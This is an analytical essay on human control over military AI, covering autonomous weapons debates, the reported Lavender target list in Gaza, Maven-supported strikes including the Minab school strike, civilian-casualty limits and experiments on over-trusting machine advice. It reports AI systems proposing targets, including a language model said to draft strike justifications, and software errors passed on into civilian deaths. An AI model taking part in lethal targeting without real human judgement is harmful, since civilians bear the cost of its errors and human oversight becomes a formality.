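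One limit the ICRC suggested was to allow only targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. The law also lets armies attack ordinary objects, but only while they serve a military use. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front but not when it returns full of evacuated families, even though it looks the same on both trips. The ICRC believed that its proposals fitted military practice at the time.

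In a legal paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC changed its argument, setting aside the ethical concerns and reasoning from existing law. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. It added that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise when a person is surrendering or wounded might amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids. In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC stressed that the aim was not to ban all autonomous weapons.

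In August 2026, before the last session of the Geneva talks, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording that would add a ban on targeting people to the states' draft and restore an earlier clause on military objectives by nature. The ban would cover the development and use of any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that makes the weapon fire, such as the heat and outline of a human body.

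Besides the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight, the paper cited the risk that police and border forces would adopt such a weapon, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. It also cited the risk that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify one.

The wording about presence, proximity or contact comes from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons because a mine also fires at whoever sets off its sensor. The precedent helps the proposal because many states have already given up one weapon of this kind. But it weakened when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty around the beginning of 2026 because they feared Russia.

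This proposal would outlaw sentry guns with an automatic mode but allow those that a soldier controls with a joystick. Target lock would remain lawful. A drone could search for tanks on its own, but not for infantry or for the motorcycles and civilian cars in which Russian assault troops often travel. The radar truck would still be a permitted target, despite the three soldiers inside.

The last result looks odd if the purpose is to keep machines from deciding about life. In a 2020 report, the ICRC and the research institute SIPRI acknowledged that the same ethical concerns could arise with inhabited targets such as military vehicles and aircraft. The proposal follows the target test, but the line it draws makes more sense as a rule about what a sensor can establish, because a radar truck remains a military objective all night, while a person may stop being a lawful target in that time.

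### Why a person is harder to recognise than a tank

A tank's shape and heat come close to settling its legal status, because civilians do not drive tanks and a tank that is a lawful target one evening will almost certainly still be one the next morning. A person's legal status often depends on facts that a camera cannot see. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he is stealing them to sell for his own profit, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The two thefts might look identical. In case of doubt, the law presumes that he is a civilian.

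Surrender has no agreed signal. Some states treat a white flag as giving up, and others only as a wish to talk. A soldier who bends down to lay his rifle on the ground may move much like one who is about to raise it. A wounded man may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines hoping to find a medic. A soldier's status can change within seconds, but the commander who switched the weapon on had to judge in advance whether every possible shot would be lawful.

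A drone's crew can communicate with the person they are attacking. In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported, a Russian soldier under attack from Ukrainian drones in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to the camera that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian positions. Nobody had given the crew a list of gestures that count as surrender, so they had to guess what he meant and find a way to answer him.

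The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce assessments such as whether a person is surrendering to formulae and code them into a target profile. This may soon stop being true, because newer software learns from examples and does not need a formula for raised hands. It might come to recognise the common signs of surrender better than a tired young soldier does. An army could also set the software to hold fire whenever its confidence was low.

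That instruction would be hard to keep in a war. Once enemy soldiers learned that the gun doesn't fire at anyone who limps or waves, some would limp and wave while they advanced. Feigning surrender to attack is illegal, but it happens. The commander would then have to choose between losing the position and changing the software to spare fewer people, in which case the gun would shoot more people who really were wounded. Human guards face the same trick, but they can react to it case by case, while a changed setting applies to everyone who approaches any gun of that type.

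### Dignity and the artillery shell

The dignity objection would remain even if machines became good at recognising people's status. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that justice depends on human reason and "cannot be delegated to automated processes". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes a related view, that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and so treats its victim as a mere object. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person who faces such a weapon cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, argues that even enemies owe each other recognition as persons. He doubts that a killing by machine can express this recognition, though he concedes that much here depends on convention.

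The usual reply is that killing someone with artillery is no more respectful. The gunner fires at a map reference and may never learn how many men were in the trench, and they cannot appeal to him. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller also questions whether human and machine killing differ as sharply as the argument requires. People designed the autonomous weapon, chose what types of target it would attack and sent it out, so it is unclear why their decision should count for less than the gunner's.

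Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a shell does not select individuals. A sentry gun in automatic mode compares a particular man with a profile and fires because his outline fits. This does seem worse than a shell in one respect. But a sniper at 800 metres also goes by an outline and a uniform. If the sniper's shot is more respectful, it is presumably because he might notice something and stop, in which case the moral difference lies in his freedom to stop. Outside legal systems such as Germany's, which give dignity constitutional force, the dignity argument alone does not seem enough to separate the sentry gun from weapons that armies have used for a century.

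### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow also wrote the best-known version of the argument from responsibility. In a 2007 article he imagined an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee the killings, the commander did not order them, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that an army therefore may not use a weapon if there is no such person.

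The ICRC's legal paper disagrees in part, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. A commander who switches on an automatic gun beside a path that farmers use is as reckless as one who mines the path. If she took every reasonable care and the gun still killed a farmer, there is a gap in accountability, but the same gap exists when soldiers make honest mistakes. Nobody was punished for killing the two airmen in the Tornado, although the people who killed them were known by name.

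Legislators could narrow this gap in accountability. A state can owe compensation for what its weapons do even if no individual committed a crime, and the lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" to provide it. A more practical worry is that a government could pass off a deliberate killing as a malfunction. Tamper-proof records of what the weapon's sensors detected and who set its limits would make this harder. These concerns support strict conditions on the person who switches the weapon on, but they do not show that a human must approve each shot however good the machine is, because the problem lies in rules about blame, which people can change.

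### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines will obey humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do, but still object to them. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, so soldiers can show mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that a machine would instead use force to the full extent the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

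Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as retold by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says that machines lack this ability to choose not to shoot.

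Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on human choice rather than compassion, to avoid the reply that soldiers also feel rage. As long as a human decides, the outcome is open, and the person targeted can hope to be spared, out of pity or even on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this openness as part of human dignity, because people need to believe that the end of their lives has not been decided in advance.

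But if openness were what mattered, an engineer could provide it by programming the gun to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The man on the trench would then have grounds for hope, perhaps better than most soldiers would give him, but hardly anyone would call the gun humane. We value Orwell's decision because he had a reason for it, which was something he saw in the man. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably answer that a random number is not an agent. That seems right, but it brings the argument back towards compassion and good judgement, and so to the question of how often soldiers show them.

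They concede that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that part of the argument would weaken if engineers built a machine that held fire even when the law allowed it to shoot, although they note that it would still spare people only because it was programmed to. They see few signs that any state plans to build such a machine.

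The restraint argument nevertheless identifies a loss that rules about accuracy would not prevent. Engineers can test whether a gun fires unlawfully, but no test of legal compliance would count killing the man with the trousers as an error. An army could therefore make its guns perfectly lawful without noticing that they kill people a soldier might have spared.

### If machines killed fewer people wrongfully

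The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that armed robots could follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until someone shoots at it before it fires. It does not panic or avenge a dead friend, and it could report crimes that soldiers cover up. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that breaks the rules. He also cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them.

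Later defenders include several international lawyers. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, think autonomous weapons may turn out to be more discriminating and precise than people for some purposes. Conroy (2024), the Kate Devitt who proposed the advance control directive, agrees in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that they could comply with humanitarian law better than people. She adds that humans carefully planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current wars, using AI that did exactly what they asked.

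Reserving the decision to fire for humans is hard to defend if a machine would wrongly shoot fewer people. Suppose that 10,000 people approach a stretch of border over some years, and that guards would wrongly shoot ten of them while a machine would wrongly shoot two. Leaving the decision with the guards then leads to eight more deaths. Anyone who defends that rule has to explain to eight families why having a human decide mattered more than their relatives' lives. Replying that the machine would have killed its two victims without respect is a weak answer.

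The argument depends on more numbers than its supporters usually mention. If the machine is cheap, the army may put guns along five times as much border. With 50,000 people passing them, the same error rate would cause ten wrongful deaths, which would erase the gain. The machines may also all make the same mistake, where human guards would make different ones. A program that takes a crutch for a rifle will do so at every post until someone corrects it.

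To find out whether soldiers or machines make fewer mistakes, researchers would need to compare them in the same situations, including the many in which the right decision is not to shoot. They could start by showing both the same recorded encounters, in which the truth about each person is known, and counting the mistakes. This test would overstate how well soldiers perform in combat, because soldiers in a laboratory do not fear for their lives. It would also overstate the machine's performance unless people tried to deceive it, as enemies do. Researchers would then need field records of every person the weapon detected, whether or not it fired, and someone outside the army would need access to those records.

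No army has published evidence of this kind. As far as anyone can show, armed sentries have been controlled by humans, and the drone war has produced claims but no reliable counts. Conroy worries that militaries are not investing in the controls, tests and knowledge of civilian surroundings that would improve compliance in practice. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until machines are shown to be good enough.

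On present evidence, full autonomy should be excluded when the target is a person. A human usually has time to look, the person's status can change after the weapon is switched on, and the claim that autonomy will save lives is a forecast. Where jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone, the drone can be limited to the target the pilot marked and made to break off if it loses sight of that person, though some attacks will then fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Only the restraint argument could justify excluding full autonomy permanently, however capable machines become, and its proponents accept that enough saved lives could outweigh it.

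### Opinion in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online about military AI in January 2026, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

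In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system lowest of all. That system's average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (One passage in the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) People had reservations about autonomous killing, but on average they did not reject it.

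The researchers also asked whether respondents objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection barely predicted support for the six uses taken together. People who objected were less supportive of the fully autonomous system (standardised effect −0.17), but belief in the benefits of AI had an effect about four times as large (0.74). People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their own army needs a technology because it is dangerous, though a survey taken at a single moment cannot confirm this.

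Such results have some legal relevance because the Martens clause, which has been in treaties on the law of war for more than a century, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke the clause, though lawyers disagree about how much legal force it has. If average opinion is evidence of the public conscience, this survey gives the opponents' case only modest support, since it shows a preference for human control but not a general demand for a ban.

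The survey also did not cover the question raised by the ICRC's proposal. An "enemy unit" may be a tank or a man on foot, and a system described as defensive probably sounds better than one that searches for people. The survey also left out South Korea, Israel, Ukraine and Russia, where such weapons are deployed. A better survey could show whether people would still object if they learned that the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, and so whether their unease is about accuracy or about the machine. It still could not show whether autonomous killing is wrong, because majorities have approved of wrongful weapons before.

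## Approving targets and civilian deaths from machine-made lists

Weapons that find and kill people without human approval are still rare, but armies have planned thousands of strikes using software that proposes people or buildings as targets for a human to approve. Proposals to ban autonomous weapons mostly do not cover these decision-support systems, because an officer formally decides on each attack.

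An officer who approves such a strike decides that a particular man or building is a lawful target and accepts that a certain number of civilians may die. The first decision is largely a question of fact, since the man either belongs to an armed group or does not. The second requires her to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Software can influence both by putting the man on a list and estimating how many people live in his house.

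### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The main public account is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers describe their work with such software.

According to the officers, the army fed the program data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned what these people had in common and looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists telling features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

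Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Officers could move the threshold, and one of them, B., said they attacked people with lower scores on days when they ran out of targets. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was a man, because the army assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women. Other software sent an alert when a target came home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night with his family inside.

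The officers also described how many civilians they were allowed to kill in each strike. One gave the limit for a junior fighter as 20 and another as 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and then rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting a battalion or brigade commander, and one officer said it accepted about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

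The army rejected much of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). It said it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify every target. It also said it assesses the military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category.

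The two accounts are partly compatible. The army mostly described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, and soldiers under pressure can fall short of their directives. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out, that would take full access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

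| Figure | Who gave it | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | Four officers | The army denies having a kill list; B. said the number moved with the threshold |
| 10 per cent wrongly marked | Officers, citing an internal sample | The army denies using software that identifies militants |
| 20 seconds per review | One officer | The army says analysts verify each target independently; Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim |
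| 15 or 20 civilians per junior fighter | Two officers | The army says it assesses each strike individually |

If the officers' figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or 17 days at 12 hours a day.

The figure of 3,700 is rough even if the officers' account is accurate. A 10 per cent error rate in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold would probably add errors that the original sample did not contain. The figure counts people the program wrongly marked, whether or not the army killed them, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

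The 20-second check could hardly have reduced the number of errors, because it removed only women. B. said most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

### What is known about American targeting in Iran

The United States has relied on AI-supported targeting in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American planners use the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built on Project Maven. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

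American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the American strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no public reporting shows software deciding on its own to attack the school.

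The speed of the work is harder to establish. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer said that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is five minutes per target. The claim comes from the company that sells the software, and it leaves out any time other people spent on review.

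The best-documented failure is the strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials who took part in it described their findings to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

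American records listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. It had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old classification into Maven, which recommended the school as a target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

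Some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated information, and the investigators could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blame the analysts who compiled the target lists. They say that comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have prevented the strike, and that AI is good at such work. This fits the investigators' account, because people made the original mistake and other people then trusted a system that passed it on. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible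 to verify the target, and saw reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

At Minab, a fixed site had the wrong label. Software that recognises objects in video can fail in another way. Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, according to Military Times. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it.

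### Estimating civilian deaths and deciding who may accept them

To estimate civilian deaths, planners mark the aim point on a map and draw the area in which the chosen bomb could kill. They list the buildings inside that area and estimate how many people are in each, based on what the building is used for, the time of day and any surveillance. Then they work out what share of those people would probably die, given the bomb and the type of building. If the estimate is too high, they can pick a smaller bomb, set the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground, or wait for a different time of day.

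If a bomb would kill three quarters of the people in a small block of flats where 12 civilians sleep, the estimate for a night strike is nine civilian deaths. It falls to three in the afternoon if only four people are home.

An estimate of civilian deaths looks more exact than it is. A one-in-ten chance that 40 people are sheltering in the cellar adds four deaths to the estimate, although the strike will kill either none of them or many more than four. War also makes occupancy figures unreliable, because people flee some houses and crowd into others. +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army's software miscounted the civilians in each household, and B. said that in the first week the officers did not really count them.

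Armies compare the estimate with a limit. Peter Gersten, an American general quoted by +972 Magazine, described how this worked in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Each target had a "non-combatant casualty value", which was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. To carry out a strike that might kill 15 civilians, Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

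So the limit determined who had to decide. If it is zero, a senior commander has to consider each strike that planners expect to kill even one civilian. If it is 20, many junior officers in operations rooms can approve the bombing of almost any family home, without anyone considering the deaths individually. One of the Israeli officers, A., said he could accept 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission".

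### Whether a fixed number can replace the proportionality judgement

An army that sets a limit on civilian deaths in advance can say that it has already made the proportionality judgement. Senior commanders and lawyers chose the limit when they had time to discuss it, and the officer on duty only applies it. This protects civilians from an officer who is exhausted or wants revenge, and it leads officers on different shifts to treat similar families alike. It also creates a record that a court or parliament can challenge, since objecting to a written limit of 20 deaths is much easier than objecting to thousands of separate judgements by individual officers.

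The opposing answer is based on the wording of the rule, under which only a concrete and direct military advantage counts. A limit on civilian deaths that depends on the target's rank reflects only a crude guess at that advantage. Suppose two junior fighters have the same rank. One is carrying an anti-tank missile towards a road that a convoy will use in ten minutes, and the other is asleep at home with 15 relatives and neighbours. Killing the first may save a dozen soldiers, while killing the second removes one rifleman from a force of many thousands. A limit of 20 civilian deaths permits both strikes without requiring anyone to consider this difference.

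The opposing answer is stronger, and the Israeli army's statement supports it. The army denied using fixed numbers of acceptable civilian deaths to approve individual strikes, rather than defending the practice. The dispute over Lavender is therefore about what the army did, and both sides accept that the law requires an assessment of each strike.

A fixed number can still be useful as an upper limit. If an army decides never to accept more than three civilian deaths for a junior fighter, and still weighs each strike below that limit, the number only adds protection. It becomes a problem when officers treat any strike below the limit as approved.

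Even a careful assessment of each strike can miss the total number of deaths a policy permits. An allowance of twenty deaths for each of 37,000 people would permit 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population. The army used far less than such an allowance, but an officer reviewing one house at a time could not have seen the total the policy permitted. Only the people who set both the allowance and the threshold could have seen it, and their decisions had the largest effect.

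The number of civilian deaths an army allows per strike can matter more than the software's errors. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes from a list with 10 per cent errors, and each strike kills the marked man and 15 other civilians, the most the army allows. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,510 civilians. Ten of those civilians were wrongly listed as fighters, and 150 died beside them for no military gain. The other 1,350 died in strikes where the software was right. Most strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows, but in this example a perfect list would have prevented only about a tenth of the civilian deaths.

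If Claude already drafts legal justifications, software could plausibly do the weighing too. A model would apply the same standard at any hour. The legal researcher Anna Greipl explains part of the appeal in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Lawyers tend to imagine the person who applies humanitarian law as perfectly rational and free of emotion, and anyone who pictures the ideal commander that way will find it easy to prefer a computer.

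One obstacle is that a model trained on past approvals would learn whatever commanders used to accept. If it were trained on the first weeks in Gaza, as the officers described them, it might learn that 15 civilian deaths are normal when killing a junior fighter. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, gave a similar warning on a panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). Some armies have unlawfully targeted men merely for being of a certain age and carrying weapons in a certain area, and an algorithm that learns from this practice repeats it. Programmers could instead ask commanders to state their values, for example that destroying a rocket launcher justifies at most three civilian deaths. But this only produces a longer table of fixed numbers, which still won't cover cases like the convoy due in ten minutes.

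The other obstacle is testing. Engineers can check an estimate of deaths against the number of people who died, and the identification of a fighter against later evidence, but nobody can check in this way whether nine lives were too many for one launcher, because reasonable commanders disagree. An army could therefore never show whether software or people weigh lives better, so the case for a human has to rest on who is entitled to make the choice. A commander can be made to explain it and can lose her post or go to prison for it. This seems a good reason to let software estimate the harm and leave a human to decide whether to accept it. On the same panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen, whose definition of human control was discussed in connection with Phalanx, also would let a system calculate safety or mission effectiveness but not make decisions about values.

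### Experiments on deferring to machine advice

All this assumes that the officer who makes the final decision uses their own judgment. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how readily people give up their own view when a machine disagrees. Participants played drone operators. They saw eight images, each with a symbol marking the place as holding enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second per image. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

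In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since participants changed their identification 65 per cent of the time even with a plain machine that answered in a text box.

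The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification. Participants also had nothing to check and had to rely on their memory of images they had seen briefly. When people are unsure of what they saw, it is reasonable to give some weight to a second opinion, but the participants overestimated how much this one was worth. An analyst with the original images and an hour to study them might be much less swayed.

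In a later experiment, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with a university education. The comparison group came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that the tendency to over-rely on AI varied with how much people knew about it. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

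The cadets changed their answer after advice in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent for the comparison group. (A summary table in the paper gives 14 and 23 per cent, which also shows the cadets switching less often.) The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

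Military education may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the other group, and someone who can recognise the aircraft has less reason to listen to advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and far more of the cadets were men. The low rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant and there was nothing to change, so they do not contradict the much higher rates in the robot experiments.

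People may also be more sceptical of a machine when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice in military dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. People's written explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them. Still, if the pattern holds, an officer might resist the software's advice on how many deaths to accept, yet trust its identification of the target and its count of the people in the house. She would then be judging whether the deaths were acceptable based entirely on information from the software.

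Better software does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied more often on an aid that was consistently accurate than on one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 200 recommendations in a row and found them all correct will see less reason to check the next one.

### When an approval counts as a decision

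An approval is a decision only if the officer could have found a good reason to refuse and acted on it. Otherwise the officer's signature adds nothing, as B. said of his own work: "I had zero added value as a human". To be able to refuse, an officer needs enough time, the right information, some grounds for judgment that do not come from the software, and the power to say no.

The time an officer needs depends on what she has to check. Twenty seconds is enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, but not to establish whether he fights for Hamas. Davison asked on the panel whether humanitarian law in effect sets a speed limit, since it requires a human judgement that takes time. Even if it does, officers could still review long lists fairly quickly. At half an hour each, 100 officers working 12 hours a day could check 37,000 names in about 15 days, and 42 officers could check 1,000 targets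 in one day.

Former officials told O'Connor that humans may be unable to keep up with systems like Maven. For targets chosen in advance, this depends partly on how many people an army employs to review them. Before the war, the Pentagon cut the units that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. A mobile launcher that is about to fire is different, because people can die while a strike on it is delayed.

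As well as time, the officer needs access to what the organisation already knows, including how old the information is and who has questioned it. More time with the same file would not have saved the children in Minab, because the analyst's 2019 note was in another system and a reviewer who saw only the official record had little reason to doubt it.

Her grounds should also be independent of the software. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a reviewer who checks recent images and public sources catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary may catch almost none, because the summary contains the same mistakes that led to the wrong targets. Having a second and third person review the same summary achieves little.

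Greipl doubts that extra time and similar safeguards will be enough, since software also influences how people interpret what they see. Someone who has read that a man is 87 per cent likely to be a militant will look at his phone calls differently. One remedy, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, is to make people think before they receive the software's advice, or to show it only on request. An analyst would then write down her own view of the target first and use the software's assessment to check it.

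An officer can have the formal power to refuse a target but be unable to use it in practice. B. remembered superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." An officer in that position needs to know that her refusal will stop the strike, at least until someone more senior has reviewed it, and that refusing will not count against her. The refusal rate gives some indication of whether officers are really checking targets. If 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong and an office rejects one name in a thousand, its review is a formality. But an office may also reject few names because the list is good. To tell the difference, an army could plant false targets in the list, with safeguards so that nobody could attack them, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would also keep reviewers alert when the software is usually right.

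Officers who meet all these conditions will still make mistakes, some of them terrible. But they would be responsible for those mistakes, and someone could ask them what they had looked at and why it convinced them.

### Errors in human-only targeting

Defenders of targeting software reply that people did this work badly before. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target. The Minab strike also began with a human mistake. B., one of the sharpest critics of how the army used Lavender, still said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

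Banning the software would not necessarily protect civilians, because an army without a list of suspects may bomb more buildings on weaker grounds. One Israeli officer thought even the strikes on junior fighters were more ethical than those on high-rise blocks, which he said the army destroyed only for deterrence.

But, as with the sentry guns, larger numbers can outweigh a lower error rate. In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army marked only a few dozen senior operatives for attack in their homes, after a long check of each. If there were 50 of them and a fifth were mistakes, ten people were wrongly on the list. A program with half that error rate and 37,000 names would wrongly list 3,700 people. The army chose to add junior fighters, but the officers said it could not have processed so many without the software.

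There is also little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm so far. Shabibi examined the early use of Maven in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found no such evidence. He could not isolate the software's effect because the military has not disclosed which strikes Maven supported. Defenders of the software have the same problem, which the military could solve by publishing the records.

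The reply also makes the wrong comparison, because a military can use both software and human judgement on a target list. The realistic alternative to a 20-second approval is the same list checked by reviewers who have half an hour, recent images and permission to refuse. When targets are chosen days in advance, no emergency excuses leaving those reviewers out. Software may one day judge whether a man or a building is a lawful target more reliably than any analyst, which would weaken the case for reserving that decision for humans. The case for reserving the decision to accept the deaths of nearby civilians would be unaffected, because better identification does not determine how many of their deaths the target is worth.

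## Treating the wounded and detaining people

A medic who puts one wounded man on a helicopter and leaves another behind may decide which of them lives. An officer who sends people to an internment camp puts them at risk of disease, hunger and violence. Most proposals for human control over military AI concern weapons and leave out both kinds of decision.

### The rules for treating casualties

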